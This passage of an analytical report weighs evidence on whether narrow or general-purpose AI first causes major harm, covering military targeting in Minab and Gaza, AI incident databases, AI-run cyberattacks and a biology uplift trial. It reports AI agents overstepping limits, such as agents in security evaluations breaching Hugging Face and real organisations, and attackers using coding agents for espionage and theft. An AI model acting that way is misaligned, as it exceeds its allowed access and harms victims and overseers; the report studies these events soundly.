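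A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, made the fullest case for that view in the news outlet Semafor. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the compound would have been a "deliberate target", a fixed site that analysts choose in advance, probably from a list built up over decades. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. People would have looked at the site again in the day or two before the strike and, if anything had seemed odd, could have asked for image-recognition software to compare old and new pictures. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

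Much of this account describes the military's normal procedures, which it may not have followed that week. The account also conflicts with the Arms Control Association's summary of Central Command's preliminary assessment. According to that summary, the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though the association calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

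In September, Bloomberg published an account from officials familiar with the Pentagon's unreleased review. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that they described several preventable lapses, none decisive alone. They said the intelligence was out of date, an order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time for checks, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who protect civilians. Some Central Command personnel had also relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data Maven draws on or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said nothing showed that its software had failed.

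These two accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Semafor's sources mostly explained how the false entry came about, for which people were clearly responsible. Bloomberg's sources also explained why nobody caught it. If they are right, the staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir says it was never meant to perform. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, which suggests that the earlier version did this poorly or not at all. Even software that works as designed can make a strike more likely if its users misunderstand what it does.

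Three sources told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts. If those alerts appeared for the school, at least one piece of software worked as intended and people overrode it. That would be the opposite mistake to trusting software that gave no warning. Staff could have made both mistakes, on different systems, but investigators assessing AI's role have to establish which of them mattered.

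The human reviews were also less independent than their number suggests. The New Indian Express reports that intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders were among those who reviewed the target, and that confidence in its military status stayed high throughout. Suppose five reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing an error. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If they all start from the same database entry and nobody checks it, five reviews are hardly more likely than one to catch an error.

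They also had little time. More than 1,000 potential targets had to be assessed within days, and Central Command had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one. If the review took three days, one person working without sleep would have had about four minutes per target. No one on the team looked at the school.

In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, and that the school building was the intended point of impact. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it adequately. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the strike came from an old entry on a long list, because a tip about a commander would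 be recent and somebody would have had to connect it with the building. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

### What would have happened without the AI

AI was a decisive cause in Minab only if 50 or fewer people would have died there without it. Earlier wars show that an army can make this kind of error without AI. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military office and their databases didn't include the embassy's current address. In 1991, the US bombed a shelter in Baghdad's Amiriyah district that it had classed as a military command centre, killing more than 400 civilians.

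AI could still have been decisive in two ways. First, reviewers may have failed to examine the site properly because they trusted Maven to do it, and a proper examination might have led them to remove it from the list. Second, without software that condensed hours of staff work into minutes, Central Command might have had to leave some targets for later in the week. Schools usually close when a bombing campaign begins, so the same missiles might have hit an empty building two days later. If so, the US attacked the school because of the database entry, but did so while children were inside because planning was so fast.

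Neither possibility has good evidence yet. A heavily defended target, or one where planners believed a commander was present, might have been on the first day's list no matter how slowly the staff worked. The review could help if it includes the planning records. Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, but a further examination followed. By October, Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, although no final decision had been made, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Until the report appears, the evidence supports no stronger claim than that AI probably contributed, and that claim depends on anonymous officials.

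### One platform, two kinds of AI

Even if the report shows that the strike would not have happened without AI, it might not show which kind of AI was responsible. Maven includes narrow image-recognition models and, according to several news organisations, Claude, a general-purpose language model made by Anthropic.

Reports differ widely on what Claude did in the campaign. Albergotti describes a model that scans and summarises documents, and says that language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. Military Times describes one that ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A model that summarises reports has much less influence over a strike than one that proposes it, but a summary can still do harm if it fails to mention a school.

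Which kind of AI was responsible, if either, depends on details that only the planning records could supply. If the site went directly from the old database to the target list, neither kind chose it. If the image-recognition models processed images of it and failed to detect the football pitch, narrow AI was at fault. If Claude moved it up the ranking and into the first day's attacks, general-purpose AI played a larger part. If staff skipped a check because they trusted "Maven", they were trusting the product as a whole and probably had no view about which component would find the error.

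Classifying the whole platform doesn't help much. Palantir built Maven for one field, so Minab would count as a narrow AI case even if the decisive component was general-purpose.

With complete logs, investigators could learn what the language model and image recognition each added to the planning for 28 February. They could rerun the planning with each switched off in turn and see whether the school remained on the first day's list. These tests couldn't show whether the people involved would have worked differently with other tools.

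Such logs may not exist. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped identify targets for American air strikes. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths in war, describes this as the US military's first such public declaration about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that Central Command afterwards said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. If a military can't tell whether it used AI in a strike, outsiders can't determine how AI affected that strike.

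### Lavender and the choice of people in Gaza

In Israel's war in Gaza, narrow AI may have made the errors itself. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to score each from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned what to look for from data on known militants. In the early weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

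According to Abraham's sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred of these people by hand, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then approved it for wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The army often bombed suspects at home, using another program to tell when they had arrived. For each junior militant, it was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

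The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack complies with international law.

If the sample was representative and Lavender marked 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants even by the army's own standard. Nobody knows how many of these people the army attacked. If it bombed only one in 50 of them, it would have killed 74 people by mistake, as well as anyone who was with them. The strikes would have taken place on different days in different buildings, so they would cross the lower line only if the campaign counts as one event.

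People made some of the most lethal choices as matters of policy, including the decision to bomb homes and the number of civilians the army would accept killing for each junior militant. But according to Abraham, AI also played an important part in the scale of the killing. In earlier wars, the army had reserved strikes on individuals in their homes mainly for senior commanders, because each strike required a long investigation. When it decided to target every Hamas fighter this way, it had too few people to investigate them all. If this is correct, Lavender was probably necessary for a campaign of that size against named individuals, although the army could have bombed Gaza heavily without it.

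This is stronger evidence about narrow AI than the Minab case, because when a classifier misjudges a person, the error starts in the software, whereas in Minab the software apparently passed on a human error. But the evidence comes from anonymous officers whose account the military disputes, and no independent investigator has published the system's records.

### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's semi-autonomous drones also mainly use narrow AI, but people still make the final decision. Typically, a pilot chooses a vehicle on a screen and the software then keeps the drone pointed at it, which matters because Russian jamming often cuts the radio link during the final approach. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

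Choosing the target is harder for software. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company and every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to the publication said they leave the decision to strike to a human operator, partly to protect civilians. These firms want customers and a good reputation, so their statements about their restraint are weak evidence of what happens at the front.

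A small drone that hits the wrong car may kill several people but is unlikely to kill 50. Such drones are therefore more likely to cause the first major harm through many mistaken strikes than through one. If a faulty update sent thousands of drones after the wrong kind of vehicle, the deaths could add up quickly, but no inquiry has documented such a case in Ukraine.

Matviyuk thought the Minab strike was aimed at coordinates someone had supplied, and that the main problem was how close the school was to a military site. He had no inside knowledge, and his point about distance is hard to reconcile with the UN mission's finding that the missiles were aimed at the school itself. His contrast with Ukraine is still useful, because a drone pilot can see the target moments before impact, while a person who approves a cruise missile may see only a label and an old photograph. A human check works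 much better when the person has a separate source of information.

### Wrongful strikes, more strikes and the start of a war

People who say that AI is already causing major harm in war may mean that it caused a particular wrongful strike, increased the number of strikes, or started a war. The evidence for these claims differs considerably.

The evidence on wrongful strikes is suggestive. The date and weapon of the Minab strike are known, and its toll is above the lower threshold, but AI's contribution is uncertain. AI's alleged contribution is much clearer in the case of Lavender, but there is no public list of the people who died because of it. Neither case yet meets the test for AI as a decisive cause.

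The claim about numbers is better supported. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. After three weeks they were still hitting 300 to 500 a day, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies cited by Al-Monitor (2026). People familiar with the Pentagon's review said that Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir's chief technology officer suggested that people would come to see the campaign as the first large combat operation "really driven" by such technology, but he was describing his own company's product.

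A high count doesn't prove that AI was necessary. On the first day of full-scale bombing in Iraq in 2003, the US-led coalition launched about 1,700 aircraft sorties and cruise missiles without anything like Maven. But it had spent months preparing, while planners in 2026 had days because negotiations collapsed shortly before the attack. AI's main effect may therefore have been to let a government order a very large assault at short notice and keep finding targets after the prepared list ran out.

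More strikes should mean more mistakes unless accuracy improves. If one strike in 1,000 kills a large group of civilians by mistake, an army that makes 300 strikes a month can expect such a disaster about once every three months, and one that makes 300 a day can expect one about every three days. Some targeting experts hope AI could also make each strike safer, for example by checking every target against public maps. An army that makes ten times as many strikes would need to cut its error rate by more than 90% to have fewer disasters overall.

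Nobody has produced evidence that AI started a war. The US and Israel attacked Iran after talks had failed, and according to published accounts, political leaders gave the order. Language models have escalated simulated crises, but no government is known to have gone to war on a model's advice. Supporting the claim would require, for example, a false warning from an AI system that led a leader to attack, or records showing that a cabinet chose war because software made a quick victory seem likely. The second is plausible, since a government that can prepare 1,000 strikes in a few days may find war more tempting. But it would be very hard to prove, because leaders who want a war have other reasons to expect to win it. Of the three claims, this one is the most relevant to the upper line, because a war can kill a million people, while a mistaken strike with conventional weapons might kill hundreds.

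## Records of incidents and AI-assisted attacks

The Minab strike led to a UN inquiry and a military review, but most harms involving AI are documented only in news stories or a security company's report. Several organisations collect these in databases. If the databases showed how often narrow and general-purpose systems do harm, they would give rough values for the two rates in the race described earlier. Using them that way requires knowing how cases come to be included.

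### How the databases work

Members of the public and specialists submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors at the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative review them. The database covers any alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system is "implicated", a definition that *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares with several others. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

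The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has automated the recording of incidents. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news platform groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, from which the monitor takes those that mention AI. One language model discards irrelevant events. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, where AI led to harm "directly or indirectly", or as hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. The OECD gives two figures for the number of entries added each day, about 10 and about 30. Even at 10 a day, the monitor would add more entries in five months than the AI Incident Database has collected in its history.

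The OECD's models also record the type and severity of the harm in each event, based on the top three articles about it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, uses a language model to do much the same for the AI Incident Database, based on the reports behind each entry. Its *AI Incident Tracker* scores 13 types of harm, including psychological harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The group says the model's scores match those of human experts about as closely as two experts' scores match each other, although it had not yet published the supporting article. It also reports that, on an earlier version of this scale, the number of incidents with moderate or severe harm of several types almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

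These scores describe the harm in the reports, whatever part the AI played in it. A fatal crash gets the same score whether or not a human driver would also have crashed. The tracker therefore estimates *H* but not *H*₀, and the reports rarely contain enough detail to estimate *H*₀. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases mostly hold high-level information, and gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The database entry for that incident gives the cause as "distributional bias", a category too broad to help an engineer find the fault.

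### The shift towards general-purpose AI

The databases mostly sort incidents by type of harm or by the system's purpose, so readers have to work out for themselves which incidents involved narrow AI and which involved general-purpose AI. In the early years, nearly all of them involved narrow AI. According to an analysis by the AI Incident Database, reports from 2015 and 2016 were mainly about racism and sexism in search results, and robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects up to 2018.

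Since 2022, press attention has shifted to software that generates images, voices and video. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, such systems now account for around half of reported incidents. These incidents involve both narrow and general-purpose AI, because the tracker's category includes programs that only clone voices as well as chatbots that draw pictures and write essays.

The change is easier to follow in a record of cyberattacks alone. The security writer Daniel Miessler built one in 2026 to find out how much attackers really use AI, as he explains in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026). On 17 November 2026, his record, *AI Hacking Incidents*, listed 289 reported attacks since 2023. Each entry covers one operation and grades the evidence that attackers used AI. The grade is "confirmed" for 146 attacks, meaning that the model's maker, the victim, a government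 or the main investigator has reported AI use and has evidence such as usage logs. Another 110 are "strong", meaning that a credible security firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. The other 33 are "suspected".

A second rating measures how much of the attack the AI carried out. The AI only assisted a person in 197 cases, was semi-autonomous in 67 and acted on its own in 25.

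| Year | Reported attacks | AI ran at least part of the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The entries' names roughly indicate the kind of AI involved. All five from 2023 involve a faked voice or face, which narrow AI can produce. Of the 27 from 2024, ten mention a deepfake or a cloned voice, and at least eleven mention ChatGPT or another language model. Most of the attacks that AI has partly run since then appear to have used agents built on language models, so general-purpose AI probably accounts for most of the growth.

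If attacks continued at the same pace for the rest of 2026, the year's total would be about 200, or 2.5 times the figure for 2025. That is faster growth than in the model where the general rate doubled every year. But the model's rate was for major harms, and most of these reported attacks did far less damage.

The rising share in the last column is better evidence than the rising total. If security companies published twice as many reports, the total would double but the share would stay the same. The share could still mislead, because companies have more reason to publicize an attack that AI ran by itself than a phishing email that AI helped to write.

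National agencies that handle cases themselves have also seen an increase in AI-assisted attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September 2026, and Italy's incident response team saw AI agents break into a large number of systems within hours. Britain, Italy and Switzerland issued such warnings in the same week of November, so they may have influenced one another's timing, but they described cases that they or the victims had found.

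### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 did

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to China had used its Claude Code agent to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The group succeeded in a "small number of cases", and AI did 80 to 90% of the work, according to The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026). The group stole data, but there are no reports that anyone was hurt.

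A less famous case may have cost more. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single attacker used Claude Code and an OpenAI model to break into nine Mexican government agencies and access 400 million tax, voting, patient and other records. If each exposed record cost an average of $2.50 to deal with, the damage would be $1 billion. Nobody has established the real figure, and the exposure of many of these records may never harm the people they describe.

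In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests, and reported a fourth case in September. Meta and Google models also caused breaches during tests. Another breach that year affected a portal of Medicare, America's public health insurance programme for older people. There is no public evidence that any of these breaches killed anyone or cost close to $1 billion.

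Attacks on infrastructure have come closer to physical harm. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that AI agents attacked five Swiss organisations and got into four. Two of the four operate critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and drinking water, but the attacks caused no major disruption. The victims came forward voluntarily, so there may be others. In the United States, officials said in August that attackers were using AI-generated code against equipment common in water systems. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that water pressure changed in some towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Iran-backed hackers reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days, without affecting the wider supply,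 but it is unclear whether they used AI.

The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) summarises an FBI alert, issued on 13 November 2026, about a freely available AI attack agent. Criminals had used the agent against organisations in finance, energy, health care and other sectors, and in some cases had gained privileged access within three hours. One compromised supplier led to attempted logins at more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The number shows how far one breach could spread, though attempted logins are not themselves damage.

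### A $6.3 billion theft

One cyberattack in 2026 crossed the lower line. On 29 October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) suggests it could be the largest financial heist ever. Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion and promised to cover its customers' losses, which leaves the company with a loss of roughly $3.5 billion.

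AI was one part of a months-long campaign against Binance. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that the hackers tricked an employee through a fake recruitment process, then used his computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to gain control of two colleagues' machines. This account comes entirely from Binance, which has some interest in making its attackers sound sophisticated. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) notes that the company's findings are still preliminary.

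AI was a decisive cause only if the loss would have stayed below $1 billion without the tool. That is possible, because the hackers needed those two machines. But they already controlled one computer inside the company and had been patient, so they might have found another way. An ordinary administrative program with the same access might also have worked just as well, in which case the AI made no difference. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers, an accusation North Korea rejects. In February 2025, the FBI had blamed the same operation, known as TraderTraitor, for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, and AI had no known part in that theft. If the FBI is right, North Korea's hackers could cross the $1 billion line without AI.

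On the present evidence, AI probably contributed to the Binance theft. News accounts describe the program only as an "internal AI tool". It was most likely built on a language model, as most such tools are in 2026, but that is a guess. If it was, the tool was general-purpose.

In the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, AI was clearly a decisive cause of the damage, since no person had decided to attack the company, but the known damage was small. Neither case meets the Californian act's definition. The Hugging Face attack happened without meaningful human supervision, which is one of the act's routes to harm, but the known damage was too small. The Binance case is large enough, but people seem to have directed the attack throughout.

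Yearly losses can approach the lower line of $1 billion without a single large event. The FBI recorded more than $893 million in losses from AI-related cybercrime in 2025, according to Nairametrics' *AI cyberattacks surge 56%, cost businesses $6.04 million per breach* (2026). A 12% increase would take the 2026 total past $1 billion, spread over many victims. The same article gives IBM's estimate that an AI-driven breach costs $6.04 million on average, compared with $5.03 million for other malicious attacks. At that average, about 166 AI-driven breaches would cost $1 billion. The difference of about $1 million between the two averages doesn't show that AI makes an attack more harmful, since attackers who use AI may choose richer targets.

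### People still run most attacks

In about two thirds of attacks chosen because they involved AI, a person did the work with AI's help. People surely do the work in a larger share of all attacks. Charl van der Walt's research team at the security company Orange Cyberdefense tracks cyber extortion, in which criminals demand money to restore a victim's data or keep it secret. The team counted about 1,500 cases in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. Some of them didn't involve AI, and none of those the team analysed was fully automated and directed by AI. Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”* (2026), a Romanian article, relays these figures from the Financial Times.

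Extortion grew quickly before attackers had capable agents, so part of the recent increase would probably have happened without these agents. Even if all 177 attacks Miessler counted from 2026 had been extortion, they would equal only about 2% of what one company found in nine months.

Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop the WannaCry virus in 2017, says criminals may be slow to change their methods because they don't need to spend money finding new software flaws if they can trick somebody into giving them a password. AI makes this kind of deception cheaper, but a person still chooses the victim. Miessler also tracks 154 freely available AI attack tools and has found only 14 of them in real attacks, which is consistent with criminals being slow to change.

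This counter-evidence is stronger for 2025 than for late 2026. The Swiss, Italian and British warnings all came after the nine months that van der Walt's figures cover, and they describe agents that do much of the work themselves. A cyberattack also doesn't have to be fully automatic to do major harm. NotPetya, a virus linked to Russia, caused about $10 billion in damage in 2017 without modern AI. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers an accidental, out-of-control attack of that kind with an AI component the worst reasonable scenario. If it happened, investigators would have to work out how far the virus would have spread without the AI component, and NotPetya suggests that it could still have gone well past the lower line.

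### Outages that were not attacks

In November 2026, Microsoft's email service, the bank JPMorgan Chase, American air traffic control and an internal network of the National Security Agency all failed within days of one another. Microsoft found no evidence of malicious activity, though many people suspected a cyberattack. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, ruled out an attack and blamed the rush to repair software.

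AI has made that rush worse by finding flaws faster than people can safely fix them. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November release addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier. Installing a fix at once may break a company's systems, but testing it properly first leaves them exposed for longer. The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026) quotes a security executive saying that emergency fixes now go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing.

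There is good evidence of AI's involvement in only one of the four outages. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) notes that officials have explicitly tied only the NSA failure to repairs of a flaw that AI helped to find. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and said the problem was unrelated to AI. The Transportation Department blamed a router that a contractor had installed, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. These organisations may prefer an ordinary explanation to an embarrassing one, but large systems also often fail for ordinary reasons.

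AI could still first contribute to a major accident through hurried repairs. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers in July 2024, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. AI did not cause that failure, but each additional emergency update that companies install creates another chance of one on that scale. Miessler's list would exclude such an accident because there would be no attacker, while the OECD's definition, which covers indirect harm, might include it.

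### Why the counts mislead

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count of incidents mixes three things. One can write their point as

$$N = r \times E \times h$$

where *N* is the number of reported harms, *E* is how much people use the system, *h* is the harm per use and *r* is the share of harms that someone reports. If *N* doubles, the system may have become twice as dangerous, or twice as popular, or journalists may have become twice as interested in it.

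Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate growth in chatbot use from changes in harm per use, looking at conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of the number of users, they calculated that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations with a harmful or inadequate reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and they give it only medium confidence. They couldn't identify any trend in harm per use for cyberattacks, because attackers don't disclose how often they use AI and most failed attacks go unreported.

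A single event can also appear many times. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that it is likely to log later articles as separate events. A death can therefore produce one entry when it happens, another when the family sues and a third when the company settles.

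A single entry can also cover hundreds of cases. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) is one item in the monitor, but it covers Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. The study included only accounts from one company and one year for which Anthropic had enough detail, yet they outnumber the attacks on Miessler's whole list by nearly three to one. Most of the misuse that AI companies know about never becomes a public incident.

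Incident records mostly miss slow harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says its scale can't capture harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. Mengesha and colleagues add that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events that the press reports in English. The hospital program that underestimated Black patients' needs would count as one incident, as would a chatbot's offensive remark, although programs of its type affected millions of people. The omission probably hides more harm from narrow AI, which has been in use longer.

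Familiarity also affects which harms the press reports. A self-driving car that hit a traffic cone was news in 2016 and usually isn't now. Suppose that narrow systems caused 1,000 harms of a certain size in both 2018 and 2026, but the press reported one in five in 2018 and one in 50 in 2026. The databases would record a fall from 200 to 20 even though the number of harms hadn't changed. General-purpose AI drew much more attention over the same period, so its *r* has probably risen. The *AI Hacking Incidents* grades may also be skewed toward general-purpose AI, since companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can confirm from their own logs that an attacker used their models, whereas the maker of a voice-cloning program that runs on the attacker's computer may never find out.

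Compulsory reporting would help. According to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has asked for better reporting of AI incidents. But the laws passed so far may make the imbalance worse. California's act and a similar New York law that takes effect in 2027 require reports only from the few companies that develop frontier models, all of them general-purpose. The European Union's AI Act also covers high-risk systems, many of them narrow, but doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports they receive.

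## Pandemics: trials of chatbots and tests of specialised biology models

Nobody has traced an epidemic to AI, so incident records don't give a rate for this kind of harm. Researchers have instead tried to measure the danger in advance by testing both kinds of AI. They give chatbots to people with no laboratory training and record what those people manage to do, and they use specialised models to design molecules, proteins or whole genomes. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the AI than without it.

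### More people able to do harm, or worse harm

Much of this research follows the distinction in Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) between large language models and what he called biological design tools, which are systems trained on biological data that help design proteins or other biological agents. He argued that language models would mainly let more people do what only a few can do now, while design tools would mainly increase the worst harm a skilled person could do. Combining them could enable many more people to cause that greater harm.

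The design tools are narrow AI by most definitions. Smith, Rose and colleagues call them "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. But Sandbrink didn't expect the boundary between design tools and language models to last. He thought that language models with further training on biological data might become the most powerful design tools, and that a design tool whose output worked without laboratory testing would help unskilled people too.

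Whether narrow AI or artificial general intelligence causes the first major harm depends more than it may seem on how many people can do harm. Suppose an expert could already start an outbreak that kills 1,000 people, and a design tool lets the expert start one that kills 10,000. The tool is responsible for 9,000 extra deaths, but it isn't a decisive cause at the lower line, because the expert would have crossed that line without it. A chatbot that enabled a novice to start the smaller outbreak would be decisive. The upper line of a million deaths doesn't require a designed pathogen either, since Covid-19 passed it many times over. A design tool would be decisive at either line mainly if controls, vaccines or existing immunity would otherwise have stopped the expert.

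### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about chatbots comes from a trial that Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading language models (77 people). The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

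Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, each participant worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose a virus that doesn't cause disease. They provided an equipped laboratory and safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with language models completed them (5.2%), and so did five people without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues express this as a risk ratio, the completion rate with language models divided by the rate without them:

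$$RR = \frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. So few people finished that three more finishers in the language-model group would have put that group ahead by nearly 40%.

The trial was too small for the completion rates that occurred. At those rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of participants would finish with the internet alone and 40.4% with language models, while outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

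The trial rules out the predicted number of finishers, because a standard 95% interval around 4 in 77 runs from about 1% to 13%, far below the predicted 27%. We can therefore safely conclude that most novices with mid-2025 models couldn't do this work in eight weeks, even in a laboratory that someone else had stocked. The models may still have made a difference, since the trial doesn't rule out that they slightly more than doubled the completion rate, as both predictions implied they would.

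Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the main outcome was calculated differently and has the same upper end by coincidence. The researchers added the pooled analysis after the event because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

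Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days earlier. The gap narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21.

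A fivefold effect lies outside both intervals. Forecasters would associate such a result in a future trial with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

Five people finished without AI, so a language model may not have been the decisive cause of every success among the people who used one. If the true ratio is 1.42 and using a model never turns a success into a failure, about 70% of the people who succeeded with a model would have succeeded without it, and the model would be decisive for the other 30%. Even at a ratio of 2.62, 38% would have succeeded anyway.

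### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The effect may have been small because chatbots couldn't supply the tacit knowledge the novices lacked. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle a sample without contaminating it. Using the models more didn't predict success at cell culture. If lack of hands-on skill is the main obstacle, better chatbots may not help novices much.

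The other explanation is that the chatbots often gave wrong answers that a novice has little chance of spotting. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND tested this explanation against the trial's records. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) compared participants' conversations with the models against their laboratory notebooks. They focused on choosing which of the supplied materials to combine, a subtask that needs no manual skill.

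The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 language-model users who requested materials asked for the right ones. But many also asked for wrong ones and then used them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and only 29 of these also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the manual stage was 12 out of 29 (41%) instead of 12 out of 56 (21%).

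The higher figure may overstate the novices' manual skill, because the 29 who made the right choices may have been more able than the rest. Still, many participants failed before manual skill could have mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. This suggests that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, but nobody has published one, so the size of the increase is a guess.

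### Written tests and the developers' own verdicts

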